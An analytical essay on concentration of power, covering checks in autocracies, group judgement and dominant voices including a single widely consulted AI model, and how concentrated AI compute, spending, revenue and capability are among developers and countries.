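Comparing autocracies with one another comes closer to isolating limits on rulers. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, distinguished personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party, army or legislature constrains the ruler. Their examples of the institutionalised kind include Mexico in its decades of one-party rule. (Vitalik Buterin probably had this working paper in mind when he remarked that personalist autocracies grow more slowly.)

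From 1961 to 2010, average growth was 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year makes income 64 per cent higher after fifty years. These are raw averages, and the countries differed in many other ways, so Blattman and colleagues adapted the democracy study's method and repeated the analysis with six measures of personal rule. The table gives the estimated difference in income between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year after a change of regime.

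| Measure | What it records | Difference in income | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | The ruler's control of offices and freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
| Veto players | Branches of government able to block policy, adjusted for how far they agree | −0.9% | Yes |
| Regime category | Whether researchers class the regime as personalist | −0.6% | No |
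| Latent personalism | The ruler's relationship to the security forces, party and army | +0.1% | No |
| Executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | No |
| Presidentialism | Concentration of power in the executive, mainly in law | +0.2% | No |

Personalist regimes did clearly worse under only two of the six measures of personalism, and the measure that most directly records limits on the executive showed almost no difference. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2025), Gehlbach said of the dangers of personal rule, "What's new is that we can now measure them." That seems too confident, because most of the correlations between the measures are only around 0.2, so they often classify the same regime differently. Mao's China, for example, counts as personalist on some and institutionalised on others.

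Blattman and colleagues found no significant difference in growth between institutionalised autocracies and democracies on any of the measures, but this doesn't show that the two grow equally fast. With the power-consolidation measure, the confidence interval for institutionalised autocracies extends to a loss of about 0.6 per cent of income in the first year, close to the 0.8 per cent that the democracy study found for all autocracies. The loss for all autocracies is also uncertain, because it was significant with only five of the eight definitions of autocracy that Blattman and colleagues tried.

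They also looked at why personal rule might slow growth. Owners may be reluctant to build factories that a ruler could seize, and subordinates may hide bad news. Using the power-consolidation measure, they found less private investment in personalist autocracies than in institutionalised ones. Using the veto-player measure, they instead found lower school enrolment and higher child mortality. Both patterns are plausible, but if personal rule slows growth through one main mechanism, these results don't show which one.

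If the purpose of checks is to avoid disasters, variation in outcomes may also matter more than the average. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which uses data from more than 180 political systems going back to 1789, reports that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Blattman and colleagues saw the same pattern after 1960, in both institutionalised and personalist autocracies. This fits the idea that dividing power prevents extremes, including some very fast growth. But autocracies also tend to be poorer, and poor countries may have less stable economies whoever governs them.

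### Gridlock and capture

Checks that stop a ruler from doing harm can also stop a government from doing anything useful. Suppose a country can change its tax rate only if three bodies agree, and their preferred rates are 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If the current rate is between 20 and 40 per cent inclusive, it cannot change, because the first body would reject any increase and the third would reject any cut.

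Adding a fourth body that prefers 35 per cent would make no difference. One that prefers 60 per cent would widen the range of rates that nobody can change, which would then run from 20 to 60 per cent. If all the bodies wanted 20 per cent, they would act as one. The number of checks therefore matters less than how much the people who control them disagree.

Some deadlock is useful because investors may be more willing to build a factory if they expect the rules to stay the same. But when the groups that can block decisions distrust the state, they may prevent it from becoming strong enough to provide basic services. *Political Economy of State Building* (Acemoglu, 2015) gives the example of Lebanon, where religious communities such as the Druze, Maronites, Shias and Sunnis hold power and keep the state weak.

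Capture happens when a body that is supposed to restrain a group serves that group instead. A regulator may depend on an industry for information or future jobs, and a government may come to depend on the AI companies it is supposed to control. Requiring more bodies to agree can make capture harder or easier. A company that wants a new subsidy must win over every body that could block it, but once it has the subsidy, it needs only one of them to block repeal. Poland's old parliament was an extreme case, because a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. In the eighteenth century, foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, which helped keep Poland weak.

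### How Prussia's assemblies lost their power

Emergencies strengthen the argument for letting one person decide, and the powers a ruler gains in an emergency can outlast it. In the seventeenth century, the rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia had to negotiate taxes with representative assemblies called Estates, in which the nobility had its own chamber. The Thirty Years' War devastated the country, and Frederick William, who came to power in 1640, wanted money for a stronger army.

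According to Acemoglu and Robinson, Elector Frederick William reached a deal with the Estates of Brandenburg in 1653. They granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let him collect the taxes himself, and in return he exempted the nobles from taxation. He then won similar concessions from the Prussian Estates.

The deal undermined both things Madison later thought a check needed. Nobles who paid no tax had less reason to resist taxes on everyone else. Once Frederick William had his own collectors, he no longer needed the Estates to raise money, and he began to tax without their consent. In 1655 he set up a war commissary that handled both taxation and the army, and he also took away the Estates' militias. By 1659, when the six-year grant was due to end, the Estates had retreated to local issues.

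The nobles' exemption can't be the whole explanation, because the Estates protested bitterly and tried to join forces against Frederick William. He broke their resistance by force and had some of their leaders arrested. By then he had tax collectors and soldiers who would carry out his orders, while the Estates had given up much of their control over his income and lost their own troops.

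## How dominant voices affect a group's judgement

When Frederick William broke the power of the Estates, he removed both the people who could stop him and the people who could tell him he was wrong. Losing the critics matters here because large organisations are useful partly for pooling what many people know. A dominant member can disrupt that pooling even if everyone means well.

### Weighted averages

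Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and the group's answer is an average of their guesses. Each person is as likely to guess too high as too low, and each has a typical error of 20 kilograms. ("Typical error" here means the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error, or variance.) If one person's error tells us nothing about another's, the variance of the group's answer is

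*σ*² × (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₀₀²),

where *σ*² is the variance of a single guess and each *w* is one person's share of the influence. The squares appear because halving someone's influence halves their contribution to the error, which divides its square by four.

This sum is the concentration index with shares of influence in place of market shares. Dividing one by the sum gives the number of people with equal influence who would be as accurate as the group. If all 100 people have equal influence, that number is 100, and the group's typical error is 2 kilograms. If one person has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, the sum is about 0.253. The group is then only as accurate as about four people with equal influence, and its typical error is 10 kilograms. Adding thousands more people to the 99 would barely reduce that error.

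Errors are rarely independent, since people read the same newspapers and learn the same rules of thumb. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the variance becomes

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × (sum of squared weights)].

Averaging reduces only the second part. The table shows what a correlation of 0.2 does to the group.

| Influence | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
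| 100 equal voices | Worth 100 (typical error 2 kg) | Worth 4.8 (9.1 kg) |
| One voice with half the influence | Worth 4.0 (10 kg) | Worth 2.5 (12.7 kg) |

A fairly small shared error harms a group's judgement about as much as a dominant voice does. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.2, even an infinite crowd is only as accurate as five independent people. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, likewise notes that as a group grows, its average settles on whatever bias its members share, which may be far from the truth.

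### Seeing other people's guesses

Influence could harm a group by making its members' errors more alike. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, in separate cubicles, and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual guesses or, for a third of the questions, nothing. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree for its own sake.

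When students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's answer did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of guesses. The group's agreement was therefore a misleading sign of reliability.

The group's answers didn't clearly get worse either, and the students' own answers must have improved. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average, 105, has a squared error of 25, which is the average individual squared error, 650, minus the variance, 625. If they see each other's guesses and move to 95 and 115, the average is still 105, but the average individual squared error falls to 125.

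When guesses move closer together but their average stays the same, people have become more accurate individually. According to Becker, Farrell confirmed this by reanalysing the Zurich data. Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's answer. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also calls the Zurich result surprising, because an earlier study had found that feedback from others improved accuracy.

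### One person at the centre

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) varied who could influence whom in online groups of 40 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. In some groups, each person saw the average guess of four others. In others, one person saw the average of everyone else's guesses, and the other 39 saw only that person's guess. Everyone could revise their answer twice. There were 13 groups of each kind, and 8 control groups whose members revised their answers alone.

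The table gives the average error of the group's answer, measured in standard deviations of people's first guesses.

| Group | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person pulled toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The equally connected groups improved in 12 of 13 cases, though not by much. In the centralised groups, the central person pulled toward the truth in 30 of 57 estimates, or about half. Averaged over all 57, the error in these groups fell by about 0.05. The central person therefore made the groups more erratic, but not worse on average. Growth similarly varies more among autocracies. This variation matters most to someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

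The loss from dominance was much smaller than in the ox example, probably because these groups weren't very accurate to begin with. If 40 people had independent, unbiased errors, their average would miss by less than 0.16 standard deviations. The actual figure was about 0.70, so most of the error was shared and averaging couldn't remove it.

Mixing guesses evenly would leave the average unchanged, but the equal groups improved because some people revised their guesses more than others. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first guesses were further off tended to revise them more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours, so the more accurate people pulled the others toward them. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this kind of difference between people instead of counting everyone the same. The method depends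 on people being stubborn because they know something, but in many organisations the most stubborn person is just the most senior.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues that the pattern of first guesses also matters. In the Zurich experiment, people guessed Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. A few enormous guesses pushed the average to 2,644, while the median was 130. Across all the questions, the plain average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3 per cent of cases. The median still counts everyone equally, but a few wild guesses have little effect on it.

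All these experiments used anonymous strangers, who had nothing to fear from disagreeing. Becker cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they were anonymous than when they could see one another. In a company, the person at the centre may also decide who gets promoted, so people may keep quiet about what they know, as in "The Emperor's New Clothes", which Weyl mentioned in the talk covered by the Harvard Gazette. Everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but until a child laughs, nobody realises that everyone else sees it too.

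### Groups that share the talking

Evidence from groups that talk face to face is weaker. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave 699 people, in 192 groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in scores. In the first of their two studies, this factor also predicted how well a group would later play checkers against a computer, while the members' average intelligence did not.

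In some of the groups, members wore badges that recorded who was speaking. Groups with more unequal speaking turns tended to score lower on the general factor, with a correlation of −0.41, which would account for about 17 per cent of the variation. But Woolley and colleagues did not assign groups to share the talking, so poor performance could have caused the inequality, for instance if one member took over because the others were stuck. When they analysed speaking turns together with the proportion of women and members' skill at reading emotions, only skill at reading emotions was statistically significant. They measured that skill by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, many people score near the maximum on this test, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

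Critics doubt that a group has an intelligence distinct from its members'. *High-performing teams* reports that Bates and Gupta found average individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *g versus c*, a meta-analysis of 857 groups by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), found a correlation of only 0.26 between the group factor and performance on other tasks. The studies covering 491 of those groups had not controlled for members' intelligence.

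Riedl, Kim and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from data on 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found that the way members worked together predicted group intelligence best, followed by individual skill. Two of them, Woolley and Malone, had also worked on the original study. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Woolley, with Kommol and Riedl, later divided the general factor into memory, attention and reasoning, and acknowledged that researchers still disagree about its components. These studies don't settle whether making people take equal turns would improve a group's decisions.

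### Many people and one AI model

An AI model that millions of people consult can become a dominant voice without anyone intending it. Suppose all 100 people guessing the ox's weight ask the same model, which has a typical error of 10 kilograms, and each answers halfway between the model's guess and their own. Each person's typical error falls from 20 kilograms to about 11, so everyone has good reason to consult the model. But they now all share half of the model's error, which raises the correlation between any two people's errors from 0 to 0.2 and the group's typical error from 2 kilograms to about 5.

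In this example, the model would help the group only if its typical error were below about 3.5 kilograms, so being better than each individual isn't enough. But if people's errors already had a correlation of 0.2 before they asked the model, and the model's error was unrelated to theirs, using it would reduce the group's typical error from 9.1 kilograms to about 6.8. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because models learn from human writing and are likely to pick up some of the same mistakes.

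Recent experiments also suggest that a group's judgement depends more on what its members add to one another than on whether they are people or machines. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, who tested groups of 2 to 16 members. Groups that mixed people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, but people's answers were more varied. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier found that showing models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent.

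Groups of AI models can also benefit from discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of models discussed questions in four domains and agreed on answers. Averaging these groups' answers was more accurate than averaging a much larger number of independent answers from the same models. The advantage disappeared when every member of a group was the same model.

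There is also evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites, access to a language model's ideas made individual short stories more creative but more similar to one another. Less variety is bad in itself for fiction, but it harms forecasting only if it makes the combined forecast worse. None of these experiments followed a whole profession or electorate that relied on one model, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be outside a laboratory.

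The same problem could weaken counterweights. If a company, its auditor and its regulator all ask one model whether a product is safe, all three may overlook the same fault. They would still have separate powers, but their combined judgement on that question would be little more reliable than the judgement of one of them.

### When one voice should count for more

Equal influence is best only if people are about equally accurate. If their errors are independent, each person's influence should be proportional to one divided by the variance of their guesses. In the ox example, one person should have half the influence if their typical error is about 2 kilograms, a tenth of everyone else's. But if the other 99 people's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, someone whose errors are unrelated to theirs should have half the influence even with a typical error of about 9 kilograms. The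 case for listening to one expert, or one AI model, is therefore stronger when everyone else tends to make the same errors.

It is hard to know who the expert is. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people who did well on one question were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next, with average correlations of 0.04 or less. But those were guessing games, and a structural engineer who is right about one bridge is much more likely to be right about another.

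Some problems also call for one good answer rather than an average. A hundred engineers can't design a bridge by averaging their drawings, but one of them may have a good design, which the others need only recognise. A larger group is more likely to include such an engineer. A central coordinator can help by bringing scattered information together. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* describes this advantage but notes that the centre can become a bottleneck.

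Gathering more opinions also takes time, and the benefit shrinks quickly when people tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, asking ten people about the ox gives a typical error of 10.6 kilograms, and asking 100 reduces it only to 9.1. When a decision is urgent, asking a few people with different backgrounds may be nearly as good as asking everyone. A ship's captain in a storm may have no time to ask anybody, but the owners can still hold an inquiry afterwards.

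### Good judgement for narrow aims

Lorenz and Becker paid people for getting close to the truth, so everyone in a group wanted the same thing. Institutions often deal with people who want different things, and a more accurate estimate does not settle whose interests should come first. A drug company in which every employee speaks freely might work out precisely how far it can raise a price before patients stop buying. Silencing its best analysts would make that estimate worse but might leave patients better off. Patients need another seller, a regulator or some other power outside the company to protect them.

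## The costs of size, the spread of know-how, and how concentrated AI is now

An outside power can protect those patients only while the drug company has not outgrown it. Economies of scale make that outgrowing more likely, because they let the largest actor pull further ahead. Yet no company or state has ever absorbed all the others. Buterin credits the inefficiency of big organisations, which slows the leader down, and the spread of know-how, which helps the rest catch up. He argues that AI could weaken both limits. Automation would remove much of the inefficiency, and closed software lets people use a technology without giving them any control over it.

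### Why big organisations slow down

Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but every layer of managers can delay or change a message. People in a large organisation also want different things. The head of a division may hide bad news to protect a budget, and the company then has to pay someone to look for it.

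Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that such costs grow faster than the number of people involved and eventually cancel the advantages of size. Companies therefore tend to grow to a certain size and then stop. The advantages include spreading fixed costs over more sales and avoiding double marginalisation, since monopolies in different industries can merge and supply each other at cost.

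A company whose workers were all AGIs, each trying to do what the chief executive wanted, might keep growing because it would not need bonuses to keep them honest or auditors to catch them cheating. Judging only by economic output, Wei Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some countries might reach the same conclusion, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI to outcompete countries that refused.

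This assumes that the AGIs are loyal, and even loyal AGIs would remove only the costs that come from conflicting aims. Copies of one model would probably share the same blind spots, so the company could lose some of the error correction that makes large groups useful. A company that owned the whole economy would also have no outside prices to help it notice that it was wasting steel.

Easy coordination also favours one country only if the others lack it. If ten countries had equally capable AI, all ten could reorganise in the same way, and none would gain on the rest. The danger is greatest when one country already leads, because if it no longer gets clumsier as it grows, it can keep the full advantage of its size.

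### Using a technology without controlling it

In the nineteenth century, selling steam engines helped spread the knowledge of how to make them, because a factory owner who bought one could take it apart. Mechanics who had built engines for one firm could also build them for another. A customer of a closed AI model can send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers, but can't inspect the model, alter it or keep a copy. The developer can also raise the price, change how the model behaves or close the customer's account.

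Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks this could give AI companies power like that of a national strike, since they could deny a whole country the software its businesses depend on. Factories usually serve a region, but a model can serve the whole world from anywhere, so distance wouldn't protect local competitors. Carvalho adds that the danger of market concentration depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the best models.

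Catching up with the leading AI developers is expensive. In 2025 Anthropic, one of the American leaders, spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer developer could make up for such a gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models.

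Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Most of a developer's compute goes into experiments, so richer developers can test more ideas. They can also outbid others for staff. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek in China.

Developers can sometimes copy an advance in AI within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. But rich developers also copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models. And if a follower needs three months to train its copy, the leader can use that time to advance further.

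Training on a stronger model's output, which people in the field loosely call distillation, helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead. It doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to smaller ones. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on its Claude models' output, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of it.

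The smaller models are less capable, however. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a smaller student model scored 72.6, and the smallest scored 28.9. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a leader with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself.

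The success of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, suggests that ordinary know-how may matter more than distillation. According to the newsletter Interconnects, K3 ranked third on one general index of model quality, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the newsletter's view, distillation contributed little, and Moonshot achieved this by scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

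### A growth illustration

Invented numbers show how much depends on the race between growth and diffusion. Suppose each actor's resources, *R*, grow continuously at a rate of 0.1 × *R*² per period. An actor with twice the resources then adds to them four times as fast. After *t* periods, its resources are

*R*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*R*(0) − 0.1*t*).

Each side's resources, *R*, grow so that 1/*R* falls by 0.1 each period. A follower that starts with 1 has 10 after nine periods, because 1/*R* has fallen from 1 to 0.1. A leader that starts with 1.1 has 110, because 1/*R* has fallen from about 0.909 to 0.009. The leader started with 10 per cent more than the follower and now has eleven times as much. If growth were proportional to resources, both would grow by the same percentage and the leader would still have only 10 per cent more.

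Now suppose the follower also gains *d* times the gap between them each period, because it learns from the leader. Call their resources *L* and *F*. The leader's percentage growth exceeds the follower's own by 0.1*L* − 0.1*F*, and diffusion adds *d*(*L* − *F*)/*F* to the follower's. The ratio therefore narrows only while

*d* > 0.1*F*.

The right side is the follower's own growth rate, so diffusion has to speed up as growth does. At the start, *d* needs to exceed only 0.1, but once the follower has 10 units, *d* must exceed 1. The table shows what happens if *d* stays at 0.2.

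| Period | Leader | Follower without diffusion | Follower with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 47 |

With diffusion, the leader's advantage shrinks from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent until the follower's resources pass 2, then grows again. Even so, the follower ends with almost half as much as the leader, compared with a tenth without diffusion.

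Without diffusion, the follower always reaches the leader's current level 0.91 periods later, both at the beginning and when the leader has eleven times as much. Someone who tracks only the delay can therefore miss a growing gap.

No real actor could follow this curve for long. The leader's resources would become infinite shortly after the ninth period, and electricity, chips and customers would run out before then. The model also has only one follower, whereas real followers can pool their resources, and it leaves out trade, war, regulation and whatever the leader learns from the follower. The result depends heavily on the assumption that growth rises with the square of resources. If growth rose with the square root instead, the lead would shrink even without diffusion, and nobody knows which curve describes AI developers.

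### AI that does AI research

AI could make growth faster than proportional by improving itself. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and design experiments, which helps the developer build the next model sooner. The developer can do this before customers or rivals have access to the model, and can run more copies if it has more compute. Epoch AI notes that this could widen the gap in capability between developers even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

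Developers are using AI in their research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that, as of October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently doubled about every month. A year of such growth would multiply that use by about 4,000, but OpenAI plans to spend only about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Growth in the use of agents must therefore slow before long or take compute from everything else. Agent use is also a measure of effort, and a researcher who runs twice as many agents may not learn twice as much.

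In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from using AI in AI research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. The gains may be limited partly because experiments take time. If a project's time were split equally between writing code and running experiments, AI that made the coding instantaneous would only double the project's speed. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI research for every developer, but it would slow the richest least.

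If the loop were already pulling the leaders away, followers should be falling further behind.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used this score to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

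An earlier analysis found an average delay of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is weak evidence that the leaders' advantage is growing, because the newer figure covers only five months of data. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why these figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a research loop, because the loop's effects would appear first in models that outsiders can't test.

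The delay also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists delays of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber skills, both from autumn 2026. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Moonshot's release, ten weeks later, of a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key tests. But the cyber delay listed for that autumn is still within Amodei's range, so catching up on general tests did not mean catching up in cyber skills.

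A half-year delay is short enough for harmful skills to spread too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai (Zhipu AI), could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The lead among closed models has changed hands often. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's index, it passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Google again in February 2026 and back to OpenAI in March. The margins were tiny compared with the uncertainty. OpenAI's best model in December scored 154.2 and Google's had scored 153.5, but the plausible range for each was more than 10 points wide. The data are therefore better evidence of a close race than of who was ahead at any moment. They also show how few companies were in the race, since only OpenAI and Google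 held the lead over these months.

Followers may still find it harder to keep up. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in compute between American and Chinese developers had not changed much by April 2026, and that this is why the gap in capability had not either. But American companies are building much larger data centres, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap may be widening.

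Followers that catch up may not share what they achieve. Baidu switched from closed to open-weight models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed ones. The spread of AI through open-weight models therefore depends partly on business decisions that a few companies can reverse, unless governments require them to share.

### Shares of compute, spending and revenue

The table applies the concentration index to compute, investment and revenue. Where shares are incomplete, it gives the lowest value the index could have.

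| What is shared | Who counts | Index | Equal actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, December 2025 | Five leading American developers | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | All companies worldwide | At least 0.115 | At most 8.7 |
| Compute owned, end of 2025 | Countries where the owners are based | At least 0.50 | At most 2.0 |
| Planned capital spending, 2026 | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 0.26 | 3.9 |
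| AI revenue, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and six Chinese companies | At least 0.41 | At most 2.4 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute AI developers used, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These are middle estimates, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

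The lowest possible index for five companies is 0.20, reached when their shares are equal. A result of 0.22 therefore means that the five are fairly well matched, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be for a sixth to join them.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American companies known as hyperscalers, run the largest networks of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent. If the other four split the remaining 46 per cent evenly, the five together would contribute 0.115 to the index. Any other split would raise that figure, and including smaller owners would raise the index further.

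Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, and their share has fallen. This figure excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Smuggling may be significant, but Epoch AI doubts that it comes to the millions of chips needed to bring China close to the American companies.

Concentration is much higher when counted by country. The hyperscalers compete with one another, but the same government can regulate and pressure all five. If the danger is a state taking over AI, an index of at least 0.50 is more relevant than one of 0.115.

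Most of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading developers. If Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the total is about 20 million, and the five developers used about 30 per cent of it. The rest goes to other cloud customers, video and advertising recommendations, and AI features in products such as search. This leaves room for challengers to rent compute, but also gives some of the existing leaders a reserve. Google DeepMind used about a third of what Google owned, so Google could expand its research quickly by taking chips from other uses.

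Investment is likely to increase the hyperscalers' holdings. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), four of them had plans as of July to spend at least $735 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from about $640 billion in January's plans. Amazon planned $220 billion, Google about $200 billion, Microsoft between $175 billion and $190 billion, and Meta about $138 billion. Not all of this is for AI. The four are almost as balanced as they would be if they spent equal amounts, but few other companies could afford to join them.

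Revenue is more concentrated than technical ability. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic earned equal amounts, the index for these eight companies would be 0.41. The calculation leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose AI earnings are hard to separate from their other earnings. Since revenue pays for research, a company only months behind in capability may struggle to stay that close.

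Open-weight models are often very cheap, so they can be widely used and still bring in little revenue. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, are Chinese. But Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter is a misleading sample, since most Claude users probably don't go through it. OpenAI alone serves about a billion people.

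### Rival models on rented hardware

Competition between models can be close even though a few companies own most of the hardware, because developers can rent chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. So Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, has started renting compute to both Anthropic and Google.

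Data centre owners have good reasons to rent to a rival. An idle data centre loses money, and a company that rents to several developers gets paid whichever one builds the best model. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would lose the rent, and Anthropic could take more business to Amazon. But this protection for developers depends on spare capacity. When every data centre is full, a developer that loses its supplier may have nowhere else to go, and an owner with its own AI lab may decide its own researchers need the chips more.

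Developers in this position resemble Galbraith's house builders, who competed fiercely with one another but bought their materials from powerful suppliers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger customers than any small builder, both use more than one supplier, and they are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute. Competition between developers can improve models and hold down prices, but it doesn't by itself limit what data centre owners charge or whom they refuse to serve.

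The owners in turn depend on chip designers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gives each side some power over the other. Google has gone furthest in making a substitute, a tactic that Galbraith's large retailers also used. Its own chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026.

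Many of Google's peers still depend on Nvidia, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Epoch AI reports that Amazon makes large numbers of its own chips, but Meta and Microsoft make far fewer. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused.

A chip designer could also gain influence over how models spread. Hugging Face, for example, runs a website where developers publish open-weight models and others download them. If a company like Nvidia owned that website, the indexes of compute and revenue would barely change, but the leading chip designer would control one of the main channels through which models spread.

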